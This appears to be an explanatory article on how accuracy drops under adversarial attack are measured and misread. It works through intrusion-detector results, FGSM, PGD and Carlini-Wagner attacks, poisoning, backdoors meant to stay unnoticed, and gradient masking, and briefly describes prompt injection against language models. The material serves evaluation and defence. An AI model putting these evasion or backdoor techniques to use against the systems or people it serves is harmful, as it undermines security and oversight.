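# When a Small Accuracy Drop Under Attack Supports a Claim of Robustness or Stability

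## The claim and the measurements behind it

A machine-learning classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as normal and hostile network connections. An attacker can try to make it fail by slightly altering an input or tampering with its training data. Researchers test for this by attacking their own models, and they often report the drop in accuracy, which is the accuracy without the attack minus the accuracy with it. When the drop is only a few percentage points, many papers conclude that the model is robust (attacks do it little harm) or stable (it will keep working as it does now).

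Khalil, Elrefaiy and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed example than most in *Enhanced cybersecurity threat detection using novel tri-metaheuristic loss functions*. They built intrusion detectors, programs that label network traffic as normal or as some type of hostile activity. They enlarged the training data with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one fabricates data and the other tries to spot the fabrications. Their best detector correctly labelled 98.73 percent of test connections on NSL-KDD, a standard collection of network records. They then attacked it with three methods, one of them at two strengths. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a detector trained only on the original data and on one that had gone through adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked inputs to learn to resist them.

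| Attack on the detector | Limit on the change (ε) | Original data only (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Proposed method (%) | Drop, proposed method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.23 | 86.45 | 98.73 | – |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 76.45 | 82.67 | 97.89 | 0.84 |
| FGSM | 0.3 | 61.23 | 78.34 | 95.67 | 3.06 |
| PGD | 0.3 | 58.34 | 75.67 | 94.23 | 4.50 |
| Carlini-Wagner | none given | 54.67 | 72.45 | 92.78 | 5.95 |

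Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that a model gets right, here 98.73 percent. Accuracy under attack, also called robust accuracy, is the share it still gets right after a stated attack. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, in percentage points. For the proposed method, the drop ranges from 0.84 to 5.95 points depending on the attack, a sevenfold range for one model on one data set, so a drop means very little unless the attack is named. Khalil and colleagues cite an accuracy under attack from the middle of the range, 95.67 percent, and write that the component behind it "provides resilience against evasion attempts".

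Percentage points and percent are easy to confuse. The same article reports a 22 percent gain in accuracy under attack, which is the relative increase from 78.34 to 95.67 percent. The gain is 17.33 percentage points. The sentence reporting this gain also attributes the 78.34 percent to models trained only on clean data, but in the table that figure is for adversarial training, and the detector without adversarial training scores 61.23 percent.

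The original table also has a column for "average robust accuracy", which lists 96.11 for the proposed method. The four accuracies under attack average 95.14, and including clean accuracy as a fifth value raises that only to 95.86. The printed averages are correct for the detectors trained on original data or with standard augmentation, but they are 0.55 to 1.00 points too high for adversarial training and for the proposed method on each of three network designs. Correcting them changes no rankings, but it increases the proposed method's mean drop from 2.62 points to 3.59. A neighbouring column overstates the loss by listing it as 3.1 percent per 0.1 of ε, when 3.1 is the whole loss at ε = 0.3 and the rate per 0.1 is about one point.

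An average over attacks also doesn't measure how the detector performs against any particular attacker. An attacker who could choose among these four methods would use Carlini-Wagner, which leaves the detector at 92.78. Choosing the best attack for each input could lower that further, because the detector may classify a connection correctly under one attack and misclassify it under another.

### How the three methods work

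The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, with respect to the input. The gradient shows in which direction each feature would have to move to make the model more wrong. The attacker shifts every feature by the same amount ε in its harmful direction:

$$x_{\text{attacked}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss})$$

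Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the direction after each one. If a step moves a feature more than ε from its starting value, PGD brings it back within that limit. Khalil and colleagues describe 40 steps of one tenth of ε each. PGD usually does more damage than FGSM at the same ε because it can follow curves in the loss that a single straight step would miss.

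The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. It minimises the squared size of the change plus a penalty that shrinks as the wrong class overtakes the right one, and it tries many weights for the penalty. Because the method doesn't fix the size of the change in advance, accuracy under it can be interpreted only alongside a cap on the change or the search; a large enough change can turn any connection into any other. The article gives a range for the penalty weight, 0.001 to 100, but no cap on the change. Its printed formula also has the true class where the attacker's preferred class should be, which would make the attack help the detector. Since accuracy fell furthest under this attack, the error is probably in the write-up and not in the code.

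### Threat model and attack budget

All three methods need the model's gradients, so the test assumes an attacker who can look inside the detector. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* uses the standard terms "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system and "black-box" for one with only limited access. The attacker's knowledge is one part of a threat model, which also states what the attacker can change and what they want. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

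The threat model for the FGSM and PGD columns above assumes an attacker who sees everything, may change any feature of a connection by up to ε, and succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label. Khalil and colleagues scaled the features to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.3 permits a shift of three tenths of a feature's whole range. A field that records whether a connection uses a given protocol can only be 0 or 1 in real traffic, but the attack may set it to 0.3. The limit also excludes changes that a real intruder might easily make, such as stretching the duration of a connection over half the range. Khalil and colleagues name packet fragmentation, timing manipulation and payload obfuscation as the evasions that matter in practice, and a test that adds numbers to a feature table only loosely approximates these.

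The attack budget is the set of limits on the attack. It can cover the size of the change, the number of computing steps, queries or attempts, or the share of the data that the attacker controls. A teaching experiment by Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, shows how much the budget matters. They trained a small network for two passes over MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, added no defence, and raised ε in steps. Clean accuracy was 98.63 percent.

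| ε | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Drop under PGD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67 | 97.58 | 1.05 |
| 0.05 | 95.03 | 93.90 | 4.73 |
| 0.10 | 84.62 | 75.14 | 23.49 |
| 0.15 | 60.20 | 32.47 | 66.16 |
| 0.30 | 1.72 | 0.41 | 98.22 |

The first two rows show drops of one to five points, the size that many papers offer as evidence of robustness, for a model that nobody had tried to make robust. A paper that stopped testing at ε = 0.05 could report only these drops, and every figure would be correct. Values of ε also can't be compared directly across kinds of data, because a change of 0.3 of a pixel's brightness range is not equivalent to a change of 0.3 of a connection's byte count. The gap between the intrusion detector's 94.23 percent under PGD at 0.3 and the digit model's 0.41 percent therefore does not measure the difference in their robustness.

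### Changed inputs, corrupted training, hostile text

The attacks discussed so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a model that has already been trained. The accuracy drop fits these attacks most naturally because each test input has a clean and an attacked version.

Poisoning attacks happen earlier, during training. The attacker corrupts the training data. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending in updates, the attacker may instead control some of the devices and send harmful updates. The budget is the share of data or devices the attacker controls, and accuracy under attack is the resulting model's accuracy. Some attackers don't want to lower this accuracy. They plant a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a chosen wrong answer, and aim for a drop near zero on ordinary inputs so that nobody notices.

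A user may word a request to get around a language model's rules, or an outsider may hide instructions in a web page or email that the model will read during a task. The NIST taxonomy calls these direct and indirect prompt injection. There is often no single right answer from which to compute accuracy, so researchers tend to report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal under a stated rule for counting attempts. Attackers can also use text against an ordinary classifier, as when a spammer writes "cust0mer" to get past a filter.

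### Three claims on one number

Authors use an accuracy drop to support at least three claims, and the evidence they need for each is different.

The most modest claim is that the model resisted this attack. Hummel and colleagues claim only this in a second experiment, on a spam filter built from DistilBERT, a compact language model. They swapped letters for digits in a few spam messages, added stray spaces and appended a friendly phrase. In the examples they display, no message went from spam to legitimate, and the filter caught one message after the swaps that it had missed before. They conclude that these edits were too weak to fool this filter, and expressly decline to call such filters robust in general. The accuracy drop is nearly enough to support a claim like this. The report should also include the attack's settings and an uncertainty estimate, because another training run or another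 sample of test inputs would have given a somewhat different drop. An author who credits a defence with the result also needs to test the same model without the defence, under the same attack.

That a model resists attackers is a claim about attacks that nobody has run. Any attack inside the threat model that does more damage refutes it. Sampling error aside, each tested attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the largest drop that an attacker could cause:

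$$\text{measured drop} \le \text{largest drop possible within the budget}$$

The detector's accuracy fell by 5.95 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack, so its worst-case drop is at least that large. How much larger depends on how strong that attack was. A strong test would use an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. The detector was instead tested on the same three attack methods used in its training, the ones it was best prepared for. The article also lists AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, among its computing runs, but the table has no column for it.

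A claim of resistance to attackers also needs a margin, the largest acceptable drop, which the researchers set before the test. Without one, a smaller drop can get the worse label. *AI-driven cybersecurity framework for anomaly detection in power systems* describes a fall in accuracy from 99.80 to 95.15 percent under FGSM as "vulnerability", though that drop of 4.65 points is smaller than the 5.95-point drop of the detector credited with "resilience". *Residual-guided hybrid framework for adversarially robust deep learning-based network intrusion detection* attributes "the highest robustness" to a model that falls from 97.88 to 81.75 percent under PGD. That model has the highest accuracy under attack of the five compared, but it lost 16 points and could still be unfit for the job.

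A claim that a model stays reliable in use concerns its performance over time, but an attack test of this sort measures the model only once, on a fixed set of inputs. *Energy-efficient intrusion detection with a protocol-aware transformer–spiking hybrid model* reports a fall from 0.96 to 0.89 under FGSM, compared with 0.94 to 0.84 for the baseline, and follows these figures with the phrase "ensuring more reliable intrusion detection". Its tests on two other data sets, where performance fell moderately, are better evidence of reliability, although they do not measure performance over time either. Showing reliability in use requires measurements over a stated period of operation, long enough for the traffic to change.

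Khalil and colleagues separately tested their system in use. It processed 8.7 million traffic samples at five organisations over four and a half months, and they report 97.23 percent accuracy. They calculated that figure from the 1.8 percent of samples that had several independent confirmations, and they warn that these may have been easier to classify. Despite this weakness, a field test is the right type of evidence for a claim about use, and the results in the attack table could not replace it.

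### Why report the drop at all

Measuring an accuracy drop takes little compute. Khalil and colleagues logged 85.4 GPU-hours for their attack tests, under 2 percent of the 4,847 for the whole project. The drop can also be used to compare models that face the same attack on the same data with the same budget. In the five-model comparison just mentioned, accuracy under PGD fell by about 30 points for a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, and by 16 for the hybrid model. That difference gives a buyer choosing between the two some useful information, even if neither figure is the worst case.

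Above all, measuring accuracy under attack is better than reporting clean accuracy alone. In *STS-AT*, the accuracy of an undefended intrusion detector fell from 99.6 to 24.4 percent under FGSM. In *Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures*, the accuracy of a detector of AI-generated images fell from 99.79 to 35.45 percent under PGD at ε = 0.01, well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing between two classes. Both had higher clean accuracy than Khalil and colleagues' detector. Many publications report only clean accuracy. In *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things*, Singhal and Kumar (2026) tabulate the best reported results of 21 works on threat detection. Several accuracies are above 99 percent, but none was measured under attack. Readers can't tell from such a table which detectors would keep most of their accuracy under FGSM and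 which would fall to around 24 percent.

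## What a drop of one to five points means in errors

Accuracy and error rate add up to 100 percent, so a drop in accuracy raises the error rate by the same number of points. A two-point drop from 99 to 97 percent triples the errors, from 1 to 3 per 100 inputs, while a two-point drop from 70 to 68 percent raises them by one fifteenth, from 30 to 32. Intrusion detectors often start with accuracy in the high nineties, where a drop of a few points can multiply the errors.

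### Absolute drop, relative drop and error ratio

Let $a$ be clean accuracy and $a'$ accuracy under attack, both written as fractions.

$$\text{absolute drop} = a - a' \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{a - a'}{a} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - a'}{1 - a}$$

The absolute drop is the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The relative drop is that loss divided by clean accuracy, and the error ratio is the error rate under attack divided by the clean error rate. The table lists all three for two invented models, two of Khalil and colleagues' detectors under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and a power-grid detector under FGSM.

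| Model | Accuracy, clean → attacked (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop (%) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, high accuracy | 99 → 97 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Invented, low accuracy | 70 → 68 | 2.00 | 2.9 | 1.07 |
| Khalil, proposed method | 98.73 → 92.78 | 5.95 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Khalil, original data only | 84.23 → 54.67 | 29.56 | 35.1 | 2.9 |
| Power-grid detector | 99.80 → 95.15 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 24 |

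The two hypothetical models have the same absolute drop in accuracy, but the high-accuracy model has a smaller relative drop and a much worse error ratio. An author could therefore use correct arithmetic to argue that the models are equally robust or that either one is more robust.

The error ratio can be badly misleading on its own. Under attack, Khalil and colleagues' detector trained only on original data mislabels 45 of every 100 connections and the proposed method mislabels 7, yet the detector's ratio is half that of the proposed method. A model that already makes many errors on clean data can't multiply them by much. At 84.23 percent clean accuracy, the ratio can't exceed 6.3 even if every answer under attack is wrong.

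A defence can also lower the ratio by making the model worse on clean inputs. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) warns that a score dividing a forecaster's error under faults by its clean error can improve because the clean error has shifted, with no reduction in the error under faults. For a classifier, suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy from 99% to 96% and accuracy under attack from 95% to 92%. The error ratio falls from 5 to 2, though the model is three points worse in both conditions.

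The most useful measure depends on the consequences of errors. The absolute drop gives the number of extra errors, so at a million connections a day, a two-point drop means 20,000 more errors, whatever the starting accuracy. The ratio matters to an operator who has staffed for the old number of errors. A team used to handling 10,000 errors a day can't easily handle 30,000, while one that already handles 300,000 may manage 320,000. A paper should always report accuracy both with and without the attack, because readers can compute all three measures from those two figures.

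### Relative measures in published tests

Authors don't always make clear which kind of drop they mean. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines "accuracy drop" as an absolute or percentage difference, and gives a 20 percent drop as an example of poor generalisation. For a model with 40 percent clean accuracy, that could mean a fall to 20 percent if the drop is absolute, or to 32 percent if it is relative.

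Tests of language models often use the relative drop, called the performance drop rate. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for attacks on prompts, the instructions that tell a model what to do with each input. The attacks misspelled words, swapped in synonyms, appended irrelevant sentences and imitated the phrasing of non-native speakers, across 13 data sets that included translation and mathematics. Zhu and colleagues considered absolute drops a poor basis for comparison because these tasks use different scores and the models start from very different levels. The average drop rate was 0.08 for GPT-4 and 0.69 for Vicuna, a smaller open model. A rate of 0.08 is a loss of 7.2 points for a model that starts at 90 percent and 4 points for one that starts at 50.

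The measure is still in use. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) applies it to ROUGE-L, a score for the overlap between a generated text and a reference text. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason about scientific images, uses the same formula under the name "predictive degradation".

*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) identifies two defects in calculating the drop rate for each question and then averaging. The first is that a few improvements can outweigh many losses, because the rate can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. A fall in score from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a drop rate of 0.875, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7. This asymmetry appears in Zhu and colleagues' results, where prompts that one attack had built against Flan-T5 gave an average drop rate of −1.39, with a standard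 deviation of 5.67, when tried on Vicuna. The second defect is that the rate is undefined when the original score is zero and a reworded question does better, so researchers leave those questions out, which biases the average.

Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h instead, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{a'} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{a}$$

Cohen's h is symmetric, is defined at zero, and gives more weight to changes near 0 and 100 percent. The fall from 99 to 97 percent gives an h of −0.15, and the fall from 70 to 68 gives −0.04. Statisticians customarily call an effect small once h reaches 0.2 in either direction. A model that starts at 99 percent accuracy reaches that threshold at about 96.0, and one that starts at 70 reaches it at about 60.5. A tripling of errors from 1 to 3 percent therefore falls below the threshold for even a small effect,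 so the convention alone is a poor guide when each error has serious consequences.

Image tests have a relative measure of another kind. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, to photographs at five severities. These are random corruptions and not attacks. For each kind of damage $c$ they add up the model's error rates $E$ over the severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick. The relative version subtracts the clean error first:

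$$\text{corruption error} = \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} \qquad \text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\sum_s (E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_s (E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}})}$$

"Relative" here means that a model's absolute drop is divided by AlexNet's, a calculation that has little in common with the performance drop rate. The newer ResNet-50 averages 76.7 percent on corruption error and 105.0 percent on relative corruption error. It therefore makes about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images, but its error rate rises slightly more when the damage is applied. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness barely changed between the two networks and that the better results came mostly from higher clean accuracy. ResNet-50 is still the better choice of the two for foggy photographs.

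A robustness measure can also favor models that are more accurate to begin with. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, uses a robustness score that combines the ratio of accuracies on clean and damaged charts with the error rate on damaged charts. For the same absolute drop, the model with lower clean accuracy gets the lower score. A model that falls from 70% to 68% therefore ranks below one that falls from 99% to 97%, while ranking them by error ratio gives the opposite order.

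### The power-grid detector, record by record

The power-grid detector had the largest error ratio in the table, and its test set is small enough to count every error. *AI-driven cybersecurity framework for anomaly detection in power systems* describes several detectors. The most accurate is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network designed for sequences. The data come from a simulated electricity grid at Texas A&M University, where attackers falsified commands to disconnect power lines and tampered with generator settings. The test set has 495 records, 405 normal and 90 anomalous, so each misclassified record lowers accuracy by 0.20 points.

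| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Errors among 495 | False alarms among 405 | Missed anomalies among 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 95.15 | 24 | not given | not given |
| FGSM, after adversarial training | 99.39 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Error counts help explain why this drop was called a "vulnerability" when Khalil and colleagues credited their detector with "resilience" despite a larger drop. FGSM multiplied the grid detector's errors by 24, while the strongest attack on Khalil and colleagues' detector multiplied its errors by less than six. Neither article gives this as the reason for its wording.

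The article doesn't break down the 24 errors by class. If all 24 were false alarms, the detector caught every anomaly and wrongly flagged 6 percent of normal records. If all 24 were missed anomalies, it caught 66 of 90, a detection rate of 73.3 percent. Accuracy would be 95.15 percent in either case, and for any split in between.

After adversarial training, the network made 3 errors under attack, which the article describes as "exceptional robustness". This is a large improvement from 24 errors, and the article helpfully reports the class counts behind it. All 3 errors are missed anomalies. They make up 0.6 percent of the test set but 3.3 percent of the anomalies, which the detector is meant to find. The unattacked network missed only 1 anomaly, so the number of misses tripled, but with counts this low, one record more or less would change that ratio considerably.

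Converting percentages into counts can also expose misprints. The article reports a further test with PGD at three strengths and finds "minimal degradation". Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are identical to three decimals in each row of the results (0.912, 0.901 and 0.851), so the drop is zero at every strength. But clean accuracy should not fall as the attack gets stronger, because clean inputs don't contain the attack, and it was 99.80 percent in the earlier test. No whole number of errors among 495 records gives 0.912 either. The rows may describe separately trained networks and a different test set, or someone may have copied one column into the other. Without an explanation, these zero drops are not evidence of robustness.

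### Rare attacks

A detector that labelled all 495 of those records normal would score 81.8 percent. The rarer the attacks, the better such a useless detector looks, and the less accuracy depends on whether the real one works. For a detector with two classes,

$$\text{accuracy drop} = p \times (\text{fall in detection rate}) + (1 - p) \times (\text{rise in false-alarm rate}),$$

where $p$ is the share of events that are hostile. In the grid test $p$ was 18 percent, so each point lost from the detection rate cost 0.18 points of accuracy. In live traffic the share can be far smaller.

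If a detector screens a million events that include 100 attacks, catches 90 of the attacks and raises 1,000 false alarms, it makes 1,010 errors and its accuracy is 99.899 percent. If an intruder then finds a disguise that halves the detection rate, the detector catches 45 attacks and makes 1,055 errors, and its accuracy is 99.8945 percent. Accuracy drops by only 0.0045 percentage points, and the number of alarms falls from 1,090 to 1,045, which the operators would probably not notice.

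Accuracy can rise even when an attack succeeds completely. If the intruder suppresses every alarm, the detector misses all 100 attacks but also stops raising 1,000 false alarms, so its accuracy rises to 99.99 percent.

Balanced accuracy removes most of this effect by averaging the detection rate and the share of normal events that the detector correctly lets pass. If the detection rate halved, balanced accuracy would fall from about 95 to about 72 percent. The two separate rates are more informative than their average, because the average doesn't show which rate changed.

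### Attacks on a few inputs

Accuracy under attack also depends on how many of the test inputs the attacker altered. If the attacker alters 4 percent of them, accuracy can fall by at most 4 points, because the other 96 percent are unchanged. A paper could therefore report "a drop of only four points" for an attack that succeeded every time.

If the attacker alters a share $q$ of the inputs, the model had a share $a_q$ of those right, and a share $r$ of these right answers become wrong, then

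$$\text{accuracy drop} = q \times a_q \times r,$$

provided that no wrong answer becomes right. A reader who knows $q$ can work backwards. With 4 percent of inputs altered and a model that was almost always right on them, a two-point drop means that about half of the attacks succeeded.

This matters in security because an intruder usually controls only their own traffic. On the 495 grid records, an intruder who altered only the anomalous ones could lower the LSTM's accuracy by at most 18 points, and the detector would then be missing every anomaly. A test that alters every record, as FGSM tests usually do, avoids this limit but measures a case in which normal users disguise their traffic too.

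The fix is to count only the attacked inputs. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) defines the attack success rate with the inputs the model originally got right in the denominator. The printed formula does a separate division for each input, which means dividing by zero whenever the model was originally wrong. The sensible reading is therefore the number of originally correct answers that the attack turned wrong, divided by the number of originally correct answers that the attacker tried to change.

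Averaging over several attacks also understates the effect of the strongest one. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the strongest attack replaced words with similar ones and had an average drop rate of 0.33, while the weakest appended phrases such as "and true is true" and averaged 0.11. GPT-4's average drop rate was 0.08, but its rate on individual tasks ranged from −0.03 on a test of logical inference to 0.27 on reading comprehension.

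### Flips that cancel out

A test compares the number of right answers before and after, but the right answers need not belong to the same inputs. Let $L$ be the share of inputs that flip from right to wrong and $G$ the share that flip from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{accuracy drop} = L - G \qquad \text{total flips} = L + G.$$

A one-point drop in accuracy might mean that one answer in a hundred changed from right to wrong, or that seven did and six others changed from wrong to right.

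The clearest measurements come from research on compression, which involves no attacker. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' answers to the same questions, one by one, before and after quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Across six quantization schemes and seven standard tests, accuracy changed by 0 to 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. Only the gentlest scheme had negligible flips. Developers usually take nearly equal accuracy as proof that the compressed model can replace the original. The models tested, Llama 2 and Yi, are old, but any model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its answers flip.

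Gains nearly equal losses, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong and, on a question with four options, only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by how close the decisions were. For each question, they computed the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. In the largest Llama 2 model, on a broad test of knowledge called MMLU, the gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances therefore changed wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit scheme altered 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones.

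Suppose the model had 60 of 100 questions right. It would lose 3 of them. About 5 of its 40 wrong answers would also change, and between a third and a half of those might become right, a gain of roughly 2. Because the gains offset most of the losses, accuracy would drop by about one point, although about five answers would have switched between right and wrong.

Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough if the benchmark closely resembles the actual use. To test other uses, they had compressed models hold open-ended conversations, which GPT-4 judged. They found that models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. Their count of flips leaves out wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers. Including these would raise the totals on multiple-choice tests by 20 to 40 percent.

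Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found the same pattern in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They compressed ten models in five ways each and compared the responses of the 50 compressed models with those of the originals on 13 data sets. In cases where the aggregate bias score had not changed significantly, 21 percent of responses flipped between biased and unbiased on a data set of multi-turn conversations, and 13 to 14 percent did on two multiple-choice data sets. An automatic classifier judged the conversations, and a validation study found that it overreported changes on some of the text-generation data sets, so the flip rates on those are upper limits.

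As in Dutta and colleagues' work, responses with high uncertainty flipped most often, 10 to 20 percent of the time across data sets, while confident ones mostly flipped less than 2 percent of the time. Changes for different groups of people also cancelled out, so an average can stay level while a model gets considerably worse for one group. Across all models, biased responses about men rose by 1.6 percent and those about short people fell by 1.1 percent, but in individual compressed models the changes were as large as an 18.6 percent rise for men and a 14.1 percent fall for short people.

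How far these findings apply to attacks depends on the attack. FGSM and PGD push each input towards a wrong answer, so they should seldom correct a mistake, and many researchers attack only the inputs that the model had right. $G$ is then zero or close to it, and the drop nearly equals the share of answers lost. Cancellation is a more serious problem when the attacker's change isn't tailored to each input. One altered prompt applies to every question in a data set, and may help with some and hurt with others. Poisoned training data produce a different model, which can lose some of the original's correct answers and gain others, as a compressed model does.

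Ackerman and colleagues measured how harmless changes to a question's wording, such as a typo, a missing question mark or a paraphrase, affect accuracy. They tested seven language models on three data sets, and average accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points in all 21 combinations. They also computed Cohen's h for each question, scaled so that 1 means a complete reversal, and averaged it both with and without the sign. For Llama 3 on factual questions, accuracy fell from 37 to 33 percent. The signed average was −0.04 and the unsigned average was 0.15, so most of the change cancelled out as some questions improved and others got worse. Flan-T5 stayed at 13 percent on the same questions, but its unsigned average was 0.06.

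### Backdoors

An attacker who plants a backdoor intends the accuracy drop to be small. The trigger, which is the pattern that activates the backdoor, might be a small sticker on a road sign or a rare phrase in an email.

Suppose a traffic sign classifier gets 98.0 percent of test images right when trained normally and 97.8 percent when backdoored, a drop of 0.2 points. If the backdoored model also classifies 99 percent of stop signs with the trigger sticker as speed limit signs, the attack has succeeded almost completely. The ordinary test set contains no stickers, so testing on it would not reveal this.

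When poisoning aims to make the model generally useless, a small drop in accuracy can still be good evidence that the defence held. Readers can learn almost nothing about backdoors from the same figure, so a paper on poisoned training has to state the attacker's aim.

To measure a backdoor, researchers add the trigger to test inputs and count how often the model gives the attacker's answer. They should exclude inputs for which that answer is already correct. In a test with ten equally common classes, these make up a tenth of the inputs, and including them would make a model without a backdoor appear to have a 10 percent attack success rate. This method requires knowing the trigger, so finding a backdoor is much harder for an owner who suspects one but has never seen its trigger.

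### What to report with the drop

A paper should give the number of test inputs and the number of errors before and after the attack, so readers can tell whether 0.4 points means two records or two thousand. It should also break the errors down by class. For a detector, that means counting missed attacks and false alarms separately. If the attacker altered only some of the inputs, the paper should report how many and the attack success rate on those alone. For a possible backdoor, it should report both clean accuracy and the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger.

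To count flips in both directions, researchers only need to save the answer to each input and compare the two runs. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports a measure of this kind alongside the plain drop, because models sometimes fail on an original programming task and solve the altered version. *BRUCE* has a separate term for answers that were right on the clean image and wrong on the damaged one.

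In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models 849 multiple-choice questions about images, first with each image clean and then with it damaged by noise, blur, weather effects or similar corruptions. They sorted every pair of answers by whether the model was right before and after the damage, which gives a full account of the changes in little space.

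| | Right on the damaged image | Wrong on the damaged image |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean image | 39.91% | 12.04% |
| Wrong on the clean image | 4.82% | 43.23% |

Clean accuracy is the sum of the top row, 51.95 percent. Accuracy on damaged images is the sum of the left column, 44.73 percent, so the drop is 7.22 points. The flips total 16.86 percent, more than twice the drop, and damage turned 23 percent of the models' originally correct answers wrong. Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers tend to change under damage, so these rates are higher than they would be for an ordinary set of questions.

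## Whether the attack was strong enough to cause a larger drop

For each test input, an attack searches the changes within its budget for one that makes the model answer wrongly. If it finds one, the input is vulnerable. If it doesn't, either no such change exists or the attack missed one, and accuracy under attack counts the input as correct in both cases.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, express this in terms of distance. Let $r(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify input $x$. A successful attack finds a change of some size $d(x)$, which can't be smaller than $r(x)$. If the attack fails, $d(x)$ is infinite. For any limit $\varepsilon$ on the change, then,

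$$\underbrace{\text{share of inputs with } d(x) > \varepsilon}_{\text{accuracy under the tested attack}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{\text{share of inputs with } r(x) > \varepsilon}_{\text{worst-case accuracy}}$$

A measured drop is only a lower bound on the largest possible drop. If a model falls from 98 to 95 percent under attack, its worst-case accuracy could be 95 percent, 60 percent or zero. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high score can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the score alone doesn't show which. A large drop is easier to interpret because it proves that the model is vulnerable, even if the attack was crude, provided that the changed inputs stayed within the budget.

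### Too few steps, missing gradients and random defences

The simplest way to get a weak attack is to take a single step, as FGSM does. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) describes FGSM as too weak to test a defence fully and notes that researchers usually use it only for sanity checks.

Even PGD can be too weak if it runs for too few steps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image models with 10 steps and then with 200, keeping the same limit on how much each image could change. They measured the share of originally correct images that each model still classified correctly. ViT-B/16 fell from 60.1 percent after 10 steps to 8.4 percent after 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 points. Seventeen of the 42 models lost at least 20 points, and the 10-step scores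 didn't predict the size of the later loss (rank correlation −0.006).

Huang and colleagues found that the gap between the damage done by a 10-step attack and a single-step attack was a better warning sign than the 10-step score. Models with a large gap tended to be the ones that collapsed under the 200-step attack (rank correlation 0.811). This is useful because the 200-step attacks took 41 GPU-hours and the 10-step attacks only about two. A tester with time to retest only 11 models would have found 11 of the 17 fragile ones by choosing those with the largest gaps, and 5 by choosing on the 10-step scores.

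No fixed number of steps is enough for every model. In a follow-up on five of the models, a 500-step attack succeeded on 27.9 percent of the images in one group that had withstood 200 steps. By contrast, when Durgule (2026) attacked a small network trained on pictures of clothing in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the loss levelled off before the twentieth step. A paper should therefore show that adding more steps no longer lowers accuracy.

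More steps don't help if the gradient is missing or misleading, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose a two-class detector gives a hostile connection a probability of 0.99999999 of being hostile. In ordinary single-precision arithmetic, the computer can round this to 1, which makes the loss and its gradient exactly zero. FGSM and PGD then have no direction to follow and may leave the connection unchanged, in which case the detector's correct answer isn't evidence of robustness. A defence that rounds each feature to a few coarse levels also removes the gradient, because a tiny change in the input usually doesn't change the output. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the model's raw scores, before they are converted into probabilities, which avoids the first problem but not the second.

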